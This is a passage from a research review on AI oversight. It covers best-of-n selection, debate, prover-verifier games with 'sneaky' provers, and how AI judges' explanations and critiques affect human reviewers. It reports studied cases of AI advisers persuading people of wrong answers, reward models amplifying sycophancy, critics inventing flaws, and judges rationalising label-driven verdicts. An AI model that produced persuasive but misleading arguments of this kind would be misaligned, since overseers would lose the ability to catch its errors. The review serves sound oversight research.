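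A majority vote of AI readers showed the same contrast. Three votes raised accuracy by about four points in debates. In one-sided cases, voting can't supply evidence that the adviser left out, and it lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

The benefit of debate depended on the verified quotations. Without them, accuracy fell in both formats, because an adviser could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. The advisers differed from the readers only in having seen the text, so the results might not carry over to a model that reasons better than its reader about evidence they can both see.

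An ordinary best-of-n system resembles the one-sided format because the user sees only the winning answer and its argument. It is less dangerous than Khan's setup when the generator is usually right, since Khan's advisers had to defend wrong answers half the time. But the system has already generated arguments for other answers and could show the best of them too. For the £80 coat, it could show the top solution ending in £75 beside the top one ending in £80. The benefit might be smaller than in a debate, because neither solution would be written to rebut the other.

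More recent evidence also suggests that arguments for false claims don't reliably sound weaker to readers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, when people weren't confident in their initial answers, AI models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. The models were less persuasive when arguing for a false claim if the person was already confident of the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

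### Measuring whether an argument exposes its errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, April 2026) proposes error verifiability, a measure of how well a reader can tell whether an answer is correct after seeing the argument for it. Plain accuracy would be misleading because if a model is right 90% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but never catches an error.

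Their measure therefore divides answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is correct and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the argument. The balanced score is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four cells once the argument is visible:

balanced score = (accuracy in cell 1 + cell 2 + cell 3 + cell 4) / 4

A rater who accepts everything gets 1 in both cells with correct answers and 0 in both cells with wrong ones, so the score is 0.5, the same as guessing. A score of 1 means the rater always reaches the right verdict.

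The table shows the cells for two generators on GSM8K, averaged over three small AI raters.

| Answer | Verdict without the argument | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | accepted | 0.595 | 0.073 |
| Wrong | rejected | 0.764 | 0.263 |
| Correct | rejected | 0.893 | 0.950 |
| Correct | accepted | 0.963 | 0.991 |
| **Balanced score** | | **0.804** | **0.569** |

DeepSeek-V3 was right on 95.9% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 77.9%, but the raters caught far fewer of DeepSeek-V3's errors. When they had rejected one of its wrong answers without seeing the argument, they accepted that answer about three-quarters of the time after seeing the argument. The procedure may explain part of that change, because the raters could reason before judging the answer alone but had to respond immediately when they saw the argument. Zhu and colleagues chose this combination because it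 matched human verdicts best.

Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to have lower balanced scores. Exceptions included Llama 4 Maverick on MATH-500, where it answered 90.3% of problems correctly and had the highest balanced score, 0.833. The best models' scores are uncertain because they depend on very few errors. With 200 questions per benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 would have made only about eight errors on GSM8K, and some of those might be mistakes in the answer key. Strong models also tend to fail on harder problems, where errors would be difficult to spot however the model explained them.

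Following one model through training avoids some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu-3.1-8B before and after a stage that trains it to favour responses people prefer. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% to 82.2%. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted without the argument, they caught 71.7% with it before this stage and 60.2% after. Errors also became harder to spot on MATH-500, although the balanced score rose because raters recognised more of the correct answers. The errors that remained after this training may also have been on harder problems.

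In a small test within the study, nineteen university students each judged eight answers to competition problems with the model's argument and eight without it. They were right 80.9% of the time with arguments (123 of 152 verdicts) and 83.6% without (127 of 152), a difference that could easily be chance. The result gives no sign that the arguments helped these students, but it is only weak evidence that they did harm. The students had passed a maths test to take part and could often work out the answer themselves, so arguments might matter more to people who can't.

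### What best-of-n does by itself

Zhu and colleagues also tested selection directly. Three small generators wrote 20 candidates per question, and the researchers repeatedly drew five and selected one by various rules. The table shows the effect of selecting the candidate that the generator itself scored as most likely to be correct, rather than a random one. An AI model rated the selected answers.

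| Generator | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 balanced score | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.0 points | −0.050 | +3.0 points | −0.029 |
| Tulu-3.1-8B | +8.8 points | +0.006 | +2.1 points | +0.002 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +4.0 points | +0.010 | +6.2 points | +0.060 |

On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, selection raised accuracy every time but made errors harder to catch with only one of the three generators. Other rules, such as choosing the longest solution or the one with the most steps, didn't consistently change the balanced score either. This is the most direct evidence on ordinary best-of-n, and it doesn't show a general harm. However, it is limited to five candidates and doesn't include a reward model trained on human preferences, the kind of judge most likely to favour convincing errors.

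Khan's experiment shows that best-of-n can make a single adviser more misleading when the judge selects for persuasiveness. But it varied the number of candidates only with AI readers. The main test with people always used best-of-16, so it can't show how much selection added to their mistakes. The claim that ordinary best-of-n makes errors harder for people to catch is therefore an inference from studies of training, deliberate persuasion and AI readers.

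It is reasonable to apply findings about training to selection when the judge has learned from hurried human ratings, because the same reward model can be used for both. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both training on a reward model and returning the highest-scoring of n candidates when a user's question implies a false belief. If 20% of candidates agree with the false belief and the reward model always prefers agreement, selecting from eight candidates gives the user an agreeing answer 83% of the time.

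Selection probably has a smaller effect than training, though, because it doesn't change the generator. The 24-point rise that Wen and colleagues measured is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of selecting among eight candidates. A judge that checks correctness by running good tests or comparing answers with a key also shouldn't favour an answer because its argument is persuasive.

### Training for arguments that people can check

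A correct answer can still be hard to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its later solutions were largely unintelligible. Human reviewers with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't solve reliably. The reward took no account of how the argument read, so the problem was not that the model had learned to persuade.

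Their remedy is a game between a generator and a much smaller judge. Each round has two stages:

1. The judge learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the original generator and from earlier rounds.
2. The generator trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the judge finds convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the judge finds convincing.

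The sneaky solutions expose weaknesses in the judge. As the judge learns to reject them, the helpful generator has to write solutions whose correctness is easier to see.

After training, the generator solved substantially more problems than before, and people could check its helpful solutions about as accurately as its earlier ones. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee, who later worked on reducing this shortfall, put the generator's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%.

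The game worked when the judge had roughly a thousandth of the generator's computing power. Training became unstable with a judge a tenth of that size, and solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow when the judge was as large as the generator. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator can too easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself.

They also tried a simpler version with no assigned roles, which rewarded the generator only for convincing the judge and retrained the judge after each round. The judge generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. The human test had design flaws, so it can't rule out a benefit. Still, the result is a reason to test with people before assuming that retraining a judge to resist exploitation also makes answers easier for them to check.

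*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses two models to try to avoid the loss of accuracy. The solver is trained only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites its solution in a form that a small judge can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, even when it is wrong. In theory, the game ends with a judge that accepts every correct translation and rejects every wrong solution.

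In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver got 57.0% of school maths problems right and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. The translations also became shorter and more structured. But the experiment used weak models and didn't test whether people could check the translations more accurately. Kim and Lee note that the original game may have done badly partly because its generator couldn't reason before writing its solution. The approach would suit best-of-n, since the translator would only have to rewrite the winner.

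Both games need problems with known answers for training, and both experiments used only school maths. A generator might not write checkable arguments on subjects where the answers aren't known.

### Rewriting with outside information

A system can also rewrite an answer's argument without training a new generator. Zhu and colleagues rewrote arguments using numbered steps, more formal wording or simpler wording, and kept the final answers unchanged. All three styles lowered the balanced score on GSM8K for all three generators tested, by up to 0.080. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. Rewriting can make an argument easier to read without giving the reader any new reason to doubt it.

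Their more successful method for maths compares the chosen solution with other attempts at the same problem. A model looks for steps where they disagree, then rewrites the solution to point out doubtful steps. This raised the balanced score for all three generators on both maths benchmarks, by 0.024 to 0.083, mostly by helping raters catch wrong answers. A best-of-n system already has the other attempts and normally discards them. But the comparison will miss an error that all the attempts share, and could cast doubt on a correct solution if most of the others make the same mistake.

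The method didn't work consistently on factual questions, where each claim needs separate evidence. For those questions, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check every claim and added visible notes to the argument wherever it found an error or couldn't verify something. The balanced score rose by 0.026 to 0.086. AI models rated the rewritten arguments in both cases, so the results don't show whether people benefit. Readers of the factual notes would also depend on the checking model being right, and a false warning could lead them to reject a correct answer.

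## What a judge's explanation does to human reviewers

An AI judge can explain its verdict to the person who has to approve the answer. Cursor's judge, for example, posts a comment explaining its choice. An explanation might help the reviewer find an error, or it might make a wrong answer look safe.

### A test for explanations

A judge's explanation improves oversight if reviewers who see it reject more wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones. If they accept more of both, the explanation has only persuaded them. If they reject more of both, it has made them warier but not necessarily better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

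Suppose a reviewer checks 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, first without an explanation and then with one of two kinds.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reviewer's accuracy | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 76% | 89% |
| Explanation A | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82% | 84% |
| Explanation B | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 84% | 94% |

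Both explanations raise accuracy, but with A the reviewer misses 14 errors instead of eight. A still raises accuracy because most of the answers are correct. With these acceptance rates, it does so only if more than two-thirds are correct. If half were wrong, A would lower accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. A merely persuasive explanation therefore looks better by this measure when the generator produces more correct answers.

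With A, the reviewer rejects 12 fewer correct answers but accepts six more wrong ones. The reviewer is therefore better off without A if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

People review an AI's answer in some of the studies below and an AI judge's verdict on someone else's text in others, but the test is the same.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

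*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. Careful human raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its majority verdict was right 87.7% of the time. People hired online did their own research and were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

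The researchers then combined the two. They treated the share of the AI's runs that agreed with its majority verdict as its confidence, and when this was 62% or lower, they used the people's majority verdict instead. This is confidence-based routing, and its effect on accuracy is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the judge's accuracy on them)

Only 280 sentences, or 14.6%, went to people. People were right on 71.3% of those and the judge on 60.5%, so using people raised overall accuracy by 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. When people could see the evidence the AI had found, but not its reasoning or verdict, their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

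Routing can't correct an error that the judge makes confidently. These figures imply that the judge made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences that no person reviewed. Those 125 are about three-quarters of the errors that remained at 91.3%.

The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the measured gain is slightly optimistic. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the judge alone.

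### Evidence helped, and supported verdicts misled

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues ran ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each, to find out what to show people. One group had no help, eight saw different selections from the AI's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw two full arguments for opposite verdicts.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the only form of help that clearly improved people's accuracy was showing them the AI's search results with the selected quotations, which raised it from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the help and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference.

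Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% on sentences where the AI was right, but they did significantly worse than the unaided group on sentences where it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. Neither a verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict clearly did so.

One likely explanation is that reasoning saves people effort, because it seems to have already established whether the verdict is right, which they would otherwise have to check themselves. The researchers cite earlier findings that over-reliance often reflects a sensible trade-off between effort and accuracy. With quotations, readers still have to draw their own conclusion, and the quotations may be relevant even if the AI's conclusion is wrong.

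More surprisingly, the confidence score didn't protect people from over-relying on the AI. The score was 62% or lower in all of these cases, and the instructions described it as the chance that the AI was right. People also saw warnings that the AI's output could mislead them. The paired arguments avoided over-reliance, but they didn't help when the AI was right either, so people may have ignored the arguments.

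After people had gained practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. In this later round, individual reviewers from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75.1%.

Deferring to the AI can reduce accuracy more for practised raters than for less practised ones. Suppose someone adopts the AI's verdict on a third of the uncertain cases, where it is right 60% of the time. Their accuracy on the uncertain cases falls by 3.3 points if they would have been right 70% of the time on their own, and by 6.7 points if they would have been right 80% of the time. Practised raters had probably also become better at finding evidence for themselves.

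Practice also complicates the comparison between 89.3% and 91.3%, because it may explain part of the difference. The people who saw the evidence worked in a later round than the unaided group, and the researchers allowed earlier participants to return. With the same routing, practised people without help later reached 90.3%.

### An advocate presented as a checker

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested what happens when an explanation replaces the source. They had 162 people each judge 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, with plausible errors that the researchers had asked a model to write. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the question and answer. The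 last group saw an AI explanation but not the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

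The last two rows follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. With acceptance rate A and accuracy C, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is (A − C + 0.3)/0.6.

By the test above, the AI explanation only persuaded people, because they accepted more correct answers but also many more wrong ones. The difference in catching wrong answers was large and statistically significant, but the differences in overall accuracy weren't significant, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the problem. The three paragraphs made people warier, and they rejected more answers, both correct and wrong, than people with the full article did.

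People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating their trust at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among people who had the article. But they didn't trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs.

Much of the harm probably came from how the researchers produced the explanations. Their prompt told the model to justify why the answer was appropriate, even when it was wrong. The model sometimes explained why the answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. But participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, so they didn't know the model had been told to justify the answers.

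If a best-of-n system selects an answer and then asks a model to explain why that answer is best, it creates a one-sided adviser like the one in Khan and colleagues' experiment. A judge asked for an impartial assessment might do less harm.

People who had the explanation were less accurate than people who had the article when judging complex answers, such as lists and summaries. The type of help made no significant difference to accuracy for short facts, such as a location.

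### Explanations that helped or did no clear harm

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a benefit on logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten questions and saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong. The students were in four groups of 20, and each group saw something different alongside those answers.

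| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

In this study, students who saw the AI's explanation followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

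The evidence is limited. The rise from 27.5% to 47.5% is an increase from 22 to 38 successful corrections out of 80 decisions. All of the decisions were about the same four questions, so the result may depend on how four particular explanations were written. The paper also reports identical test statistics for error recovery and overall accuracy. That looks like a copying mistake, and it leaves the statistical strength of the recovery result unclear.

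In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to fact-check with the help of an AI that was wrong about half of them. Everyone could open two source documents in the same window. One group saw an explanation that used the documents to justify the AI's verdict. A second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

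People used the AI's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with a justification of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of its certainty. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the researchers planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a real increase of four points. The task also made caution easy because participants could choose more research without penalty.

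Most participants read the evidence. Of the 208, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. By comparison, 10–28% of people followed the links in earlier studies that linked to outside pages. But explanations partly replaced reading. Among participants who had no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% in the groups that had one.

### What could account for the split

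The table compares the studies. The middle column shows how often people were right, or used the AI's answer, when the AI was right. The last column shows how often they were misled, or failed to find the right answer, when the AI was wrong.

| Study and change in what people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, quotations added | 71.3% → 79.3% | 38.5% → 36.0% |
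| Irons and colleagues, explanation instead of article | 91% → 98% | 26% → 60% |
| Cohen and colleagues, explanation added | 62.5% → 89.2% | 72.5% → 52.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, justification added | 72.8% → 76.1% | 35.5% → 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for certainty added | 72.8% → 71.4% | 35.5% → 32.1% |

The most obvious difference is access to the source. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an explanation, and the fact-checkers had the documents. The CSIRO group that accepted so many wrong answers had only the explanation. But access can't fully explain the difference, because people in the DeepMind study could see the quotations alongside the AI's reasoning and still followed its wrong verdicts.

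The kind of error probably matters too. A wrong explanation of a logic question has to contain a false claim or a faulty step, which a careful reader can find. In fact-checking, an explanation can leave out the decisive evidence even if every sentence in it is true.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation also has to suit the form of the task. In a separate experiment, students completed visual patterns with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time. Those who saw verbal explanations corrected 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Applying a verbal explanation to a picture may take extra effort. The explanations may also just have been worse, because they came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

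Students in both the logic and picture experiments were paid for each correct answer, so pay doesn't explain the contrast between the two. But it might help explain why the LSAT students read more critically than the CSIRO participants, whose pay didn't depend on accuracy.

None of these studies varied the possible causes separately. A useful experiment would have people review the same answers with and without the source. Half the explanations would come from a model told to justify the answer and half from a model told to check it.

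### Critics that look for flaws

A judge can list the flaws it finds instead of justifying a verdict, which gives the reviewer specific claims to check. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, writes critiques of code. According to Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. They also note that when it found more real flaws, it also invented more.

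An invented flaw can lead a reviewer to reject a correct answer. In the earlier example of 80 correct and 20 wrong answers, a reviewer who rejects everything the critic flags would reject every correct answer in which the critic invents a flaw.

| | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | False alarms, as a share of all flags | Reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough critic | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% | 80% |
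| Cautious critic | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 25% | 88% |

The cautious critic makes the reviewer more accurate but misses eight errors, compared with four for the thorough critic. A reviewer with time to check each complaint might prefer the thorough critic, since checking can remove false alarms but can't recover errors the critic missed. If half the complaints are false, though, a busy reviewer may stop reading them.

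OpenAI has since faced this choice with an automated code reviewer. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tools are needed because AI systems write more code than people can thoroughly check. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the team chose to reduce false alarms rather than catch every flaw, to keep developers' trust. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of accuracy, because a developer might change sound code after a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one.

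The summary of a talk by Trębacz reports 80% positive reactions to the tool but identifies over-reliance as a new risk. If developers stop looking for problems that the critic doesn't mention, they are in effect treating a lack of criticism as approval. A critic can therefore also lead people to believe that code is correct, even though its output never includes an argument for this.

Invented flaws can be hard to recognise. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers of research papers, describes reviews with confident, specific criticisms of figures the models had never been shown. These cases were rare, but an author or editor who didn't know what the model had received could easily take the criticisms seriously.

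Even an accurate critique can narrow a reviewer's attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports signs of this in a small feasibility study, where a detailed AI critique covered a broad range of evidence but also influenced which issues human supervisors considered.

### Whether the stated reason drove the verdict

An explanation can be convincing without describing how the judge reached its verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, plausible if it makes sense to people, and useful if it helps them with their task. The human studies above measure usefulness and don't show whether the explanations were faithful.

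*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests one part of faithfulness. Its judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. The researchers keep the summaries fixed and either hide their labels, show the correct ones, swap them, or replace them with official-looking badges that carry no information.

A judge isn't relying on the text alone if its verdict changes with the labels. If the verdict stays the same but the stated reasons change to suit the labels, at least some of those reasons are rationalisations. For example, a judge might praise a summary as fluent when it is labelled as a language model's work, and praise it as close to the source when it is labelled as the older software's. Tapwal and colleagues found substantial rationalisation of this kind.

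The remedy makes the judge collect evidence before it can form a preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary for each criterion, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from those notes alone and ranks them by score. This made verdicts and reasons much less sensitive to labels. This result doesn't prove that the reasons are faithful, because a judge could ignore labels and still respond to something it never mentions, such as length.

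Faithful explanations can also fail to help people. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarised how a judge detects harmful content as a set of rules. The rules closely matched the judge's behaviour, but participants struggled to understand them. Compared with an earlier method, the rules improved understanding only marginally, yet participants found them significantly more useful. Reviewers' own opinions are therefore a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

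Netflix compares its judges' reasons with human ones. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how these judges screen short messages about why a viewer might like a title. When a judge rejects a message, its reason goes back to the generator as an instruction for the next draft, so a judge that rejects a bad message for the wrong reason can make the generator fix the wrong thing. The system drops a message after three failed revisions.

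Netflix measures this with

reasoning agreement = messages that people and the judge reject for the same reason / all messages that people reject

If people reject 100 messages and the judge rejects 90 of them, 70 of those for the same reason, the judge catches 90% of the bad messages and its reasoning agreement is 70%. A second model decides whether two reasons match, and it agreed with people on 98.6% of 300 pairs. This result supports the comparison, but matching two reasons is much easier than judging a message. The second model also comes from the same family as the judge, so the two may make the same errors.

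Another model uses the mismatches to rewrite the judge's instructions. Kong and colleagues compared this method with a version that corrected only wrong verdicts. On two of the three requirements, correcting the reasons as well helped the judge catch more bad messages, though on one it also made the judge reject more good ones. On the third, the judge was already close to its best, and the two methods did equally well.

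Netflix's post *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge: Building, Aligning, and Monitoring at scale* (14 October 2026) recommends aligning a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts, according to FORSMILE's Japanese account, *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026).

A judge's explanation can match human reasons without being faithful, because the judge could learn to state the reasons people expect while something else drives its verdicts. That may not matter much for Netflix, since the generator needs a correct instruction whatever its source. It matters more to a reviewer who uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the verdict. Netflix also compares reasons only when people and the judge both reject a message, so its check doesn't cover the explanations users usually see in best-of-n, which accompany answers the judge preferred.

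### Designing the review

Reviewers need evidence they can check, such as a quotation in context, an input on which a program fails, or a proof step that another candidate contradicts. It should appear beside the answer, because people are much less likely to follow a link. The system should also show where the evidence comes from. When Warren and colleagues removed the names of sources, some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

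A system can also ask for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the AI's, a technique called cognitive forcing. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, but the technique doesn't make a poor explanation informative. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 students answered visual puzzles and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer, then again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

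When students' first answer differed from the AI's, the least confident switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time and the most confident 36% of the time. Committing to an answer first may protect people from bad advice but also make them resist good advice. Usefully, it also gives the system a record of what the person thought beforehand. If explanations change more judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right, the developer should remove or redesign them.

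Asking reviewers for an independent judgement on every answer takes time. Confidence-based routing can limit this work to cases where the judge is uncertain, but people should also review a random sample of the cases where it is confident, because more than half of the DeepMind judge's errors occurred there.

The main measure should be the miss rate, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept, reported alongside the share of correct answers they reject. A developer needs about 80 wrong answers for each version of the explanation to distinguish a miss rate of 40% from one of 20% by the usual statistical standards. If only 5% of the system's answers are wrong, finding 80 would take about 1,600 ordinary reviews, so it is more practical to plant known errors. Those errors should resemble the ones reviewers will face. In best-of-n, the best source is wrong candidates that the judge ranked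 first.

The measurement also has to be repeated because the reviewers and the material change. During its tests, Netflix had at least three people rate each of about 300 messages a week. An alert went out if the judge scored more than two standard deviations below the average rater. This threshold allows for weeks when the messages are hard to judge, but it also lets a worse judge pass when the raters disagree more. Human review found problems that the agreement scores didn't reveal, including messages that met every requirement but still read oddly.
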